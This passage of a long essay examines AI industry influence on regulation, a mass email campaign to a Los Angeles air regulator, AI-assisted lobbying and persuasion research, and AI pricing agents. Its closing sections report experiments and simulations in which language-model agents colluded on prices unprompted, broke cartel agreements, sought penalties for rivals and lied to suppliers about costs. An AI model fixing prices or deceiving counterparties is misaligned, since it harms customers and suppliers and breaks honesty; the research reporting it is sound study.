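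Changes to a bill are easier to document than the motives behind them. If a new draft of the FRONTIER Act turned its floor into a ceiling, and the wording matched a text that a network had circulated, it would be hard to call this a coincidence. It would still be unclear whether the legislators had preferred a ceiling all along, though staff emails or testimony might settle that.

### Three theories of political pressure

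In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry's firms can organise because they are few and each has a lot at stake, while each voter loses too little from a bad rule to have a reason to study it. The industry can give politicians the votes and money they need, and in return it may want subsidies, control over prices, or barriers to new competitors.

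One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, the same kind of rule that the railroads fought over in *Noerr*. States with better roads had looser limits, as would be expected if legislators cared only about road damage. But limits were also looser where more farmers used trucks, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. This pattern fits a contest between interests better than a purely technical judgment.

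Leading the Future, with a handful of donors who have billions invested in AI, looks much like Stigler's organised minority. His account fits the voters of 2026 less well because it relies on voters being inattentive. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. An industry can get a rule it wants by spending less when the public isn't watching, which may be why the network's advertisements often avoided mentioning AI.

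Gary Becker, whose account of fines gave the deterrence condition, published *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* in 1983. In his model, one group receives a subsidy and another pays for it through taxes. Both spend money on political pressure, and the result depends on how effective each group's pressure is relative to the other's. Taxes and subsidies also create waste, so the losers lose more than the winners gain. For example, a policy might give firms $10 million but cost everyone else $15 million. The greater the waste, the more reason the losers have to fight the policy. Becker therefore expected competition to favour less wasteful policies, other things being equal.

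The waste-water rule shows how much that last condition covers. The residents downstream had twice as much at stake as the factory, but each could leave the lobbying to the others. Becker accounted for this by including a group's ability to control free riding in his measure of its effectiveness. His model is therefore consistent with the factory winning, but it then gives less reason to expect competition to produce good policies.

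Becker's idea that pressure provokes counter-pressure fits the two networks well. Brad Carson, a founder of Public First, called Leading the Future "the forcing function" for his group. When Public First Action announced in June that it had raised $80 million, its organisers attributed the surge in donations to a backlash against its rival's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If such efforts cancel out, both sides can spend large sums with little effect on policy.

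But competition protects only organised interests. AI money supports both networks, and their donors broadly want AI development to continue. Even Public First's super PAC received more than $2 million from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employees in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A voter who wants fewer data centres, or no frontier AI at all, could not count on either network to argue for that.

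The economist Bruce Yandle described a different arrangement, in which groups with opposite values support the same rule. Baptists want the state to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers want the ban because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers profit from the Baptists' respectable argument. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to state regulation, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, because large developers can afford compliance costs that would ruin a smaller competitor. The institute accepts that many of the advocates are sincere.

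Public First, which draws on safety advocates and on Anthropic, is an obvious candidate for such a coalition. One way to check is to look at which companies the rules would burden. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does little to keep small firms out. Anthropic might still gain if it already does what the law requires and its large rivals do not. That advantage would be smaller than expected under the theory, and it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic supported the law to gain it or because it thought the law was right.

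### Two studies of industry influence

Researchers were studying the industry's influence before the super PACs appeared. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A law that companies lobbied for therefore doesn't count if it serves the public interest.

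They sorted the ways of exerting influence into 15 mechanisms. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. Donations are another of the 15 mechanisms. The interviews took place before either network existed, so they don't show how important experts consider election spending now.

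The numbers show how many experts mentioned a mechanism and don't measure how often it changes a law. Experts may also be more likely to mention what they have seen themselves, and the interviewees did not include the industry's own lobbyists, who might know more about what works. The study leaves private threats out of its detailed discussion on the grounds that they are less relevant in the United States. The 2026 campaign makes that choice look doubtful, although Leading the Future made its warnings publicly.

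In a larger survey, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) from Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and its collaborators compiled 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports. They looked for these patterns in 100 articles published between 2023 and 2025 around the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 cases. The most common kinds were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and evasion or disputed interpretations of laws on antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour.

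This is a useful picture of the tactics that appear in public, but 249 is not a count of captured policies. Journalists report a chief executive's speech more readily than a private meeting, and they write more about AI policy during a summit. A claim that regulation slows innovation may also be sincere, and is sometimes true. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, it would contribute to capture only if it helped produce a policy that harmed the public.

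### Capture or agreement

In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills that both OpenAI and Anthropic had backed, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Both bills may have changed substantially before they passed, so these first versions only illustrate what AI companies might support and why.

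Support from two fierce rivals might mean that a bill is sensible or that it protects both of them. The list of supporters isn't enough to tell which, because the two-part definition covers both the bill's effect on the public and what caused it.

The effect on the public depends a lot on the certifiers. Glaeser and Shleifer's case for inspection over lawsuits fails if companies can defeat the inspectors too cheaply. A certifier paid by developers has a reason to be lenient, since it may lose customers if it is strict. Wei and colleagues list influence over private auditors and standard-setters as a mechanism of capture and suggest funding such bodies independently of the industry.

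The R Street Institute expects competition to have the opposite effect, because a careless certifier would lose credibility and then business. One of its examples is credit-rating agencies, but before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid these agencies for ratings, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed. Competition helps when customers want accurate assessments, but a developer that needs a certificate to defend itself in court may prefer a lenient certifier.

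Support for AB 1405 is some evidence that a company isn't hoping for lenient auditors, since a company that was would have little reason to want a public register and a channel for complaints. But the evidence is weaker if enforcement is weak, because companies lose almost nothing by supporting a register that never removes an auditor.

Comparing the successive drafts would help show what caused the outcome. If the companies endorsed a text that legislators had already settled, agreement is the more likely explanation. If a defence against lawsuits became broader after developers asked for it, over the objections of people who represent the injured, capture becomes more plausible. It would also help to know whether the companies accepted anything expensive and, a few years later, whether any certifier had refused to certify a major developer.

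The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic is a limited safeguard here. OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides in the fight over federal preemption, but both companies can be sued when their products injure someone, so they share an interest in limiting liability. In Becker's model, a group resists a policy because it expects to lose from it. Opposition to limits on liability would therefore have to come from future plaintiffs, most of whom don't yet know that they will have a claim.

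## AI-written comments to a Californian air regulator

Campaigns can spend on elections to change who makes the rules, or they can change what current officials think the public wants. In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air pollution regulator for the Los Angeles area, received more than 20,000 emails opposing two rules on gas appliances, and its board voted the rules down. The emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that sells what it calls an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

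There is no proof that AI wrote the emails or that the emails changed the vote, though people now cite the case as one in which AI defeated a regulation. Whether the people named on the emails had agreed to send them is a separate and probably more serious question.

### The rules and the campaign

Gas furnaces and water heaters emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog. The district spent nearly two years on the two rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). The rules would have set sales targets for electric heaters and imposed fees on companies that make, distribute or install gas ones, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. Households could still have bought gas appliances. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new asthma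 cases.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign against them. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database, and that this produced the 20,000 messages. People inside the district said an agenda item usually received only a handful of comments.

Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. But the firm has more than 100 clients, so this doesn't show who funded the campaign. Nothing in the reporting suggests that an AI agent planned any of it.

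The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 on 6 June. It then voted 7 to 4 to consider less strict options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

### Whether the senders agreed

The number of emails made the district suspicious, and its cybersecurity team asked a small group of the supposed senders whether they had written or authorised them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. The district said it had too few replies to reach a definite conclusion.

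That seems right. If the five were a random sample of all the senders, the share of unauthorised messages could be from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 messages. The five may also not have been typical, because people whose names a stranger has misused have more reason to answer, and invented people can't answer.

Clevinger suggested that the three might have forgotten. People do forget online forms they clicked through in a hurry, but similar denials elsewhere make that explanation less convincing. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written letters sent in their names to the Bay Area's air regulator through another platform, Speak4 (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, 2026). CleanTechnica (2026) describes similar complaints about CiviClick from local officials in North Carolina, in disputes over gas infrastructure.

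Later accounts also overstated the evidence. A coalition of Californian cities and counties told legislators that "many" of the people the district contacted had disowned their messages, according to an official analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). An opinion article, the Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), calls the whole campaign a flood of fake comments and asks prosecutors to look into fraud and identity theft. Three of the five people who replied to the district disowned their messages, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show that most of the 20,000 messages were fake.

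The district could have learned much more by writing to a large random sample of senders within a few days. If 200 people had replied and 60% had denied sending a comment, the margin of error would have been about 7 percentage points, although the people who replied might still have differed from those who didn't. The Bay Area regulator has indicated that it may replace email with a web form. If the form sent a confirmation link to each address, nobody could submit a comment using a stranger's real email address without that person's help. Someone could still invent a person and open an email account in that name.

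Checking identity documents would make it harder to invent commenters, but it would also exclude some real ones. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, points out that California's open meeting law for local government lets people comment without giving their names. A tenant who wants to criticise her landlord at a council meeting may need that protection.

### Fake comments before language models

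In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

Both sides benefited from fake comments. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal for $4.2 million, or about 50 cents each. The campaign paid marketing firms to recruit real supporters, for example with gift cards or a prize draw, but most of the firms used names and addresses they already had and falsely claimed that those people had consented. A 19-year-old student used software to generate false names and addresses, and submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under them.

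The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew about the forgery. This is relevant to the South Coast case because a consultant could believe a campaign's messages were genuine while a supplier further down the chain was inventing them.

Many of the 2017 fakes were identifiable from their text. The data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million comments supporting repeal that followed one template, with synonyms swapped in to make them look different. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, set aside the form letters and duplicates and found that 99.7% of the remaining 800,000 or so comments opposed repeal. Both methods rely on mass-produced comments resembling each other. A language model can write each comment from scratch, with its own anecdote and tone, so neither method would work well on comments written that way.

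But AI would not have made the 2017 campaigns much cheaper. The broadband companies mainly paid for names and apparent consent, and a language model cannot supply a real person's consent.

### Whether AI wrote the emails

CiviClick advertises AI help with writing custom letters in place of the usual form letters. The first version of the newspaper's article, which Government Technology ran as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, said in its text that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. After it appeared, Clevinger told the paper that AI had not written these letters, although other campaigns were using the tool. Citing confidentiality agreements, he would not explain how the company had produced the messages or identified the people it contacted.

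The reporting gives no independent evidence for or against his denial, but the emails might provide some. If thousands of them share whole paragraphs, they probably came from a template. If they make the same few points in thousands of different wordings, AI is the more likely source, because most people who respond to a mass appeal don't write their own letter.

Whether the named sender consented to a comment matters more than whether AI wrote it. A resident who asks a chatbot to turn her worries about heating costs into a clear letter has made a real comment, but a letter that a consultant writes himself and sends in her name without asking her is a forgery.

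California responded to the case with a law about AI, SB 1159, which state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced soon after the story appeared. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. It also provides that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would.

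If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the emails, this ban would probably not have covered them, even if most of the supposed senders had never heard of the campaign. General laws against fraud might cover them. The section containing the ban sets no penalty, so the size of the fine in the deterrence condition depends on what other laws a prosecutor can use. CiviClick supports SB 1159 and says its platform already complies.

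AI-written comments are also hard to detect. SB 1159 lets agencies use the verification tools that an earlier law requires large AI developers to provide, but the committee's analysis says those tools are for audio, images and video, so they don't help with an email. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed the bill, worries that officials will have to interrogate people to find out whether they used AI, or will wrongly dismiss someone as a machine. KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) quotes Cabaldon, who was thinking of small local governments, asking how they could find "three or four real human beings" among 30,000 automated comments in 48 hours.

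Another option is to require campaigns to disclose automation. California already has a law against deceptive bots, but according to the committee's summary, it covers attempts to influence a sale or an election, not a vote by an air board. It might be more useful to require campaigns to disclose who organised and paid for them. The board would then have known that 20,000 emails came from a single campaign, and who had paid for it. A label saying only that AI had helped with the wording would not have given the board this information, and would also have applied to the resident with the chatbot.

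### Whether the emails changed the vote

People inside the district told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. The district's spokeswoman would not comment on that. The influence could have been anything from making a member nervous to changing the result. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, and a 6 to 6 tie would also have defeated them, so the emails changed the result only if they swayed at least two members.

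The board was under other pressure too. Klink said almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Two days before the vote, Antonio Villaraigosa, a candidate for governor, asked the district to reject them, according to San Diego Voice & Viewpoint. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, and the US attorney, Bill Essayli, warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost.

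People had raised these worries before June. In *May 2025 Agency Updates* (Keith, 2025), a memo to local governments, the district said it had already revised its approach in response to public concerns about consumer choice and economic effects.

Members' own explanations don't show whether the emails persuaded them. Supervisor V. Manuel Perez's office said in *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025) that he voted no because of the financial burden on homeowners and small businesses. Klink's campaign was also about cost, so a member persuaded by the emails would give the same reason as one who had never opened them.

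Better evidence would show how members intended to vote before the emails arrived. If six of the twelve had already decided to vote no, the rules would have failed even without the emails. If eight had privately told staff that they would vote yes, the emails would look much more important, although the threat of a federal lawsuit would still be a competing explanation.

### What a large number of comments tells an agency

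When an American agency proposes a rule, it invites public comments to find facts and arguments it has missed, not to hold a vote. Federal agencies have to respond to significant objections, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored one. A plumber who shows that electric water heaters won't fit in many older apartments tells the agency much more than a thousand people who write only that they dislike the rule.

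But politicians sit on the South Coast board, and they have good reason to care how many people are angry. The number of comments used to be a rough guide to that, because writing one took enough effort to put off people who didn't care much.

A campaign can mislead a regulator about public opinion even when every comment is real and sincere. The district has more than 17 million residents, according to Canary Media. Suppose 8 million of them favour a rule, 5 million oppose it, and the rest have no view. If one person in a million on each side writes without prompting, the board gets 8 comments in favour and 5 against. If a consultant then persuades 20,000 of the opponents (0.4% of them) to click a button, the board gets 8 in favour and 20,005 against, even though more residents favour the rule than oppose it.

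Agencies could ignore the number of comments and weigh only their content. This would deal with most form letters, and an agency that wants to know what the public thinks can survey a random sample. Weighing only content works less well against a campaign that uses AI to write fifty different technical objections, each plausible enough to need an answer. If an engineer needs four hours to check each one, the whole set would take one person 200 hours, or five weeks. AI makes it easier to put this kind of pressure on an agency. The agency can use AI to sort the objections and find the ones that overlap, but someone still has to decide which are correct.

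### How well AI can lobby

In January 2023, the legal researcher John Nay tested whether a language model could do part of a corporate lobbyist's job. He gave summaries of bills in Congress to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, along with companies' descriptions of their business from their annual filings. He had the model label each bill as relevant or irrelevant to the company, with an explanation and a confidence level. If the label was "relevant", the model generated a letter asking the bill's sponsor to change the bill in the company's favour.

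The model judged bills' relevance correctly about 75% of the time. This was only about four percentage points better than always answering "irrelevant", since about 71% of the bills were irrelevant. An earlier version of the model scored only about 52%, so performance was improving quickly. Nay did not test whether the letters would persuade anybody. Models have since advanced so much that his figures are mainly of historical interest.

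The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would answer AI-written emails. In 2020, they sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, on subjects such as guns, health care and schools. Students wrote some of the emails, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the others. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was lower by less than two percentage points. This suggests that legislative offices could not reliably filter out text from a model far weaker than today's. A reply doesn't mean that the legislator changed her mind, or that anyone read the email closely.

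*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about persuasion itself, from four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI system or a human, either of which was trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for their research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

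AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. That is a problem for public debate about a technical rule, because residents would struggle to tell which claims about costs or asthma were false.

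Talking to AI also led people to donate more. After talking to AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fading matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change public opinion permanently, but less to a campaign like Klink's, because a resident only has to stay persuaded until they email the board, perhaps a day later.

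The participants were paid volunteers, and the conversations in the opinion experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. A regulator may only skim a letter, and will usually hear from the other side as well. The experiments are therefore better evidence about recruiting members of the public than about persuading officials. A campaign that recruited people this way would also be harder to fault, since the commenters would be real people who believed what they wrote, at least when they wrote it.

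The same tools help people who could never afford a lobbyist. In Britain, Hannah and Paul George built a service called Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours fighting a planning application near their home. It reads an application, looks for grounds to object, and writes the letter. The California committee also noted that AI can help people with disabilities take part. The residents downstream of the factory, who each had too little at stake to attend a hearing, might spend five minutes on an AI-assisted letter. But they would still have to hear about the repeal in time, and a company with a database of half a million contacts has a large advantage there.

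### Small changes to bills

Lobbyists can draft changes to a legal text as well as send letters asking for them. Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in 2023 that AI could be especially good at what the political scientist Amy McKay calls microlegislation, meaning small, little-noticed changes to a bill that serve a narrow interest. An AI system would generate many possible amendments, predict the effects of each, and choose those that helped the client most while attracting the least attention. It could then work out which legislators to approach.

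Suppose a bill requires a filter at any factory that discharges more than 100,000 litres of waste water "on any day", and a lobbyist gets this changed to "on average over a month". If the worst polluter on a river releases 600,000 litres on each of four days in a 30-day month and nothing on the others, it averages 80,000 litres a day and no longer needs a filter. The new wording looks like a sensible allowance for unusual days, so a legislator could vote for it without realising that it exempts this factory.

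This is a forecast. Current models can easily draft the wording, but predicting who would benefit is harder because it depends on facts that may not be public, such as the factory's discharge schedule. The lobbyist also needs a legislator to propose the change. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT, and its sponsor told his colleagues only afterwards. This shows that legislators may not notice where a text came from, but the ordinance was about replacing stolen water meters, and the sponsor had no hidden client.

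Legislative staff could use the same method in reverse, asking an AI system who would gain from each amendment and by how much. They would have to check every amendment, while the lobbyist needs only one to get through, but this seems manageable because even a long bill attracts only hundreds. Checking an amendment that appeared an hour before the vote would be much harder, particularly if staff could not get the factory's discharge records.

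## AI agents that fix prices or move benchmarks

Prices can restrain a company without any official making a decision. If a shop charges too much, its customers go to the shop next door. Published prices also determine what a company owes when it breaks a contract. Under American sales law, a seller who fails to deliver can owe the buyer the difference between the market price and the contract price. A factory that agreed to sell 10,000 tonnes at $50 a tonne and delivers nothing owes $100,000 if the market price is $60, but only $50,000 if someone has pushed the published price down to $55.

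Collusion removes the restraint that competition places on prices, because a seller's competitors overcharge too. Benchmark manipulation corrupts a second restraint, the published figures that people use to settle contracts, such as the average price of a day's trades. People made the decisions in the lawsuits and election campaigns of 2025 and 2026, but in several experiments AI agents have raised prices or moved benchmarks without anyone telling them to.

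### Why high prices can last without an agreement

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every period each firm sets a price and then sees what the other charged. The table gives one firm's profit in a market that economists have often used to test pricing software.

| The firm's price | Its rival's price | The firm's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.3 |
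| $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.7 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.2 |
| $1.92 | $1.66 | $20.1 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because when both firms charge it, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.92. But when both firms charge $1.92, either can earn an extra $7.5 by cutting its own price to $1.66. If they competed only once, both would be tempted to cut, and the high price would not last.

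If they meet again, the rival can respond. Imagine that both firms charge $1.92 until one of them charges less, and then charge $1.47 forever. A firm that undercuts gains $7.5 once and loses $11.4 in every later period. Let δ be the value a firm places today on a dollar it will receive next period. The high price lasts if

41.2 − 33.7 ≤ (33.7 − 22.3) × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …)

The sum in the last bracket equals δ/(1 − δ), so the condition holds when δ is at least about 0.4. For firms that change their prices daily, δ is very close to 1, so the punishment could be much milder. A single period at $1.47 would be enough if δ is at least about two thirds.

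How quickly the rival notices matters more. If the rival took ten periods to notice, the undercutting firm would gain $75, and the punishment would have to last seven periods to cancel that gain. This is one reason regulators worry about software that tracks competitors' prices by the minute. Collusion is also harder with more firms. When n firms sell identical products and the cheapest takes every customer, δ has to be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

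The firms never have to speak to each other. Each only has to expect the other to respond to a price cut.

### Pricing software that learned to avoid price cuts

Emilio Calvano and colleagues put two programs into this market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). The programs used Q-learning, which scores every available price in every situation and adjusts each score according to the profits that follow. They tried prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the best score. They typically ended up earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have given them.

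To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both then returned to high prices over several periods. The forced cut usually lost money, as expected if the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Collusion weakened as competitors were added, with the programs capturing 85% of the extra profit when there were two of them, 64% when there were three and 56% when there were four.

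These programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, which would take centuries at one price a day. A competitor could also exploit them easily. A language model can start setting prices without any special training, so *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-4.

Each period, each of two agents received its costs, the prices of both firms over the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written the period before. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival being an AI system. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

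Over 42 runs of 300 periods each, the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the prompt reminded the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability than when it reminded the agent that charging less than its competitor usually sells more. A manager who had never thought about collusion could have written either reminder, but the one about profitability led to profits close to a monopolist's.

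Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of the punishment mechanism. When one agent lowered its price, the other tended to lower its own for several periods, and this response was stronger under the prompt that led to higher prices. The agents' notes contained warnings about price wars. To test whether these warnings affected pricing, the researchers returned the simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with one of the warnings, and reran it. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

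That is good evidence that worry about price wars can raise prices, but it doesn't show how much of the increase this worry explains. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Some agents also charged more than a monopolist would, which would reduce even a perfect cartel's profits, so skilful collusion probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

### Do real markets work like this?

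GPT-4 is now obsolete, but Fish and colleagues report in an August 2026 version of their paper that the results also hold with GPT-5.2. The results also held when demand varied at random, when one firm had an advantage, and when the two firms used different pricing agents. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested agents in a market where firms choose quantities of several products rather than prices, and the agents divided the products between themselves.

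Other work suggests that collusion is easy to disrupt. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that when one agent is more patient than the other, prices rise only about half as far above the competitive level. Unequal access to data reduced the increase even more, and adding competitors broke up the collusion. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not break it up, because the smaller one tended to follow the larger one's prices. Companies that buy pricing agents from different suppliers may therefore still collude, especially if only two or three companies are competing.

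The sensitivity to prompts is also only limited reassurance, because the wording that leads to higher prices is more profitable. An operator could choose the wording that leads to lower prices, but a company that tries several prompts and keeps the most profitable one will tend to select for collusion without intending to.

Some of these programs may also be failing to compete rather than colluding. Hadfield and Koh discuss work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggesting that learning programs settle on high prices because they stop experimenting too early. Making them experiment more pushed prices towards the competitive level. If too little experimentation is the main cause, more capable agents would lower prices because they would discover that undercutting pays. But if the main cause is punishment for undercutting, more capable agents would anticipate it and could keep prices high.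 The result with GPT-5.2 fits the punishment explanation somewhat better.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. This pattern suggests that competition weakened, because software that was only better at judging demand should also have helped stations with no competitors.

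Human managers may behave in the same way as pricing agents. Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu, who found that managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while others overestimated the profit from undercutting. Pricing agents might give every company the equivalent of a skilled manager, which would hurt customers wherever less skilled managers had kept prices down.

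### Cartels in a vending-machine simulation

Agrawal and colleagues found in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) that language-model sellers colluded more when they could write to each other. *Vending-Bench 2*, by the AI safety company Andon Labs, describes a single-player game in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Its score is the money in its bank account at the end. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

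The instructions encourage ruthlessness. An early prompt told the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work for Anthropic, quotes a later prompt containing a threat that the company would shut down underperforming agents. Neither prompt told the agents to form a cartel.

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three other models to charge $2.50 for most items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that across five Arena games in June, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing, and that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals but GPT-5.5 never did. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described one of its plans as "technically collusion, which is risky", and then went ahead with it.

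In the July games, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus cut its price to $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

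This agreement failed partly because Opus's response was too mild to discourage cheating. Suppose that customers buy 30 bottles of water a day, split equally among three machines when prices are the same. At $2.15, each machine makes a profit of $6.50 a day. A machine that charges $2.14 and takes all the customers makes $19.20, a gain of $12.70. If the others match its price the next day, it makes only ten cents a day less than it did at $2.15, so its gain would last 127 days. If they cut their prices to cost instead, two days of lost profits would cancel the gain.

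Over the series, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also tried to divide the market by product. It became a wholesaler to its rivals and offered them discounts only if they kept to the retail prices it wanted. It threatened a price war if they refused.

By September, the next version of the model no longer colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either, but all three models still deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 told one supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price.

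Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 in the single-player game, averaging $9,235 against $11,182. That game has no competitors, so refusing to join cartels can't explain the difference.

The simulation shows that recent models can organise a cartel and that some have done so without being told to collude. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so in a real business. The researchers acknowledged that a handful of games provides anecdotes rather than a reliable comparison between models. The models also knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. Similarly, Opus 5.5 may have behaved well because it recognised a test.

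Management accepted complaints but never acted on them, so the agents faced no risk of a penalty. Testing whether sanctions would have stopped the cartels would require an experiment with an enforcer who acts. The game also ended after a year, so no agent had to worry about retaliation on the last day. Firms that expect to compete indefinitely have more reason to keep an agreement.

### How a trading agent moves a benchmark

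LIBOR, once the most widely used benchmark for interest rates, was an average of banks' estimates of what they would pay to borrow. Traders at several banks asked colleagues to adjust those estimates to suit their trading positions, and the resulting scandal led regulators to favour benchmarks based on actual trades. These are harder to fake, but traders can still influence them. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, start from the problem that the people whose trades determine a benchmark may also profit from moving it.

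Suppose a benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of everything traded in an hour. Other people trade 1,000 units at $50. A trader then buys 100 units at $51 although they are worth only $50, which loses the trader $100 and raises the benchmark to about $50.09. If the trader also holds a contract that pays the benchmark price on 10,000 units, the contract gains about $909.

In general, if others trade N units, the manipulator trades q units, and the contract covers C units, overpaying is profitable when

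C > N + q

The contract has to cover more units than people traded in the hour. Real contracts often do, because far more money can depend on a benchmark than changes hands in the trades that set it. Currency benchmarks, for example, can rely on a few minutes of trading.

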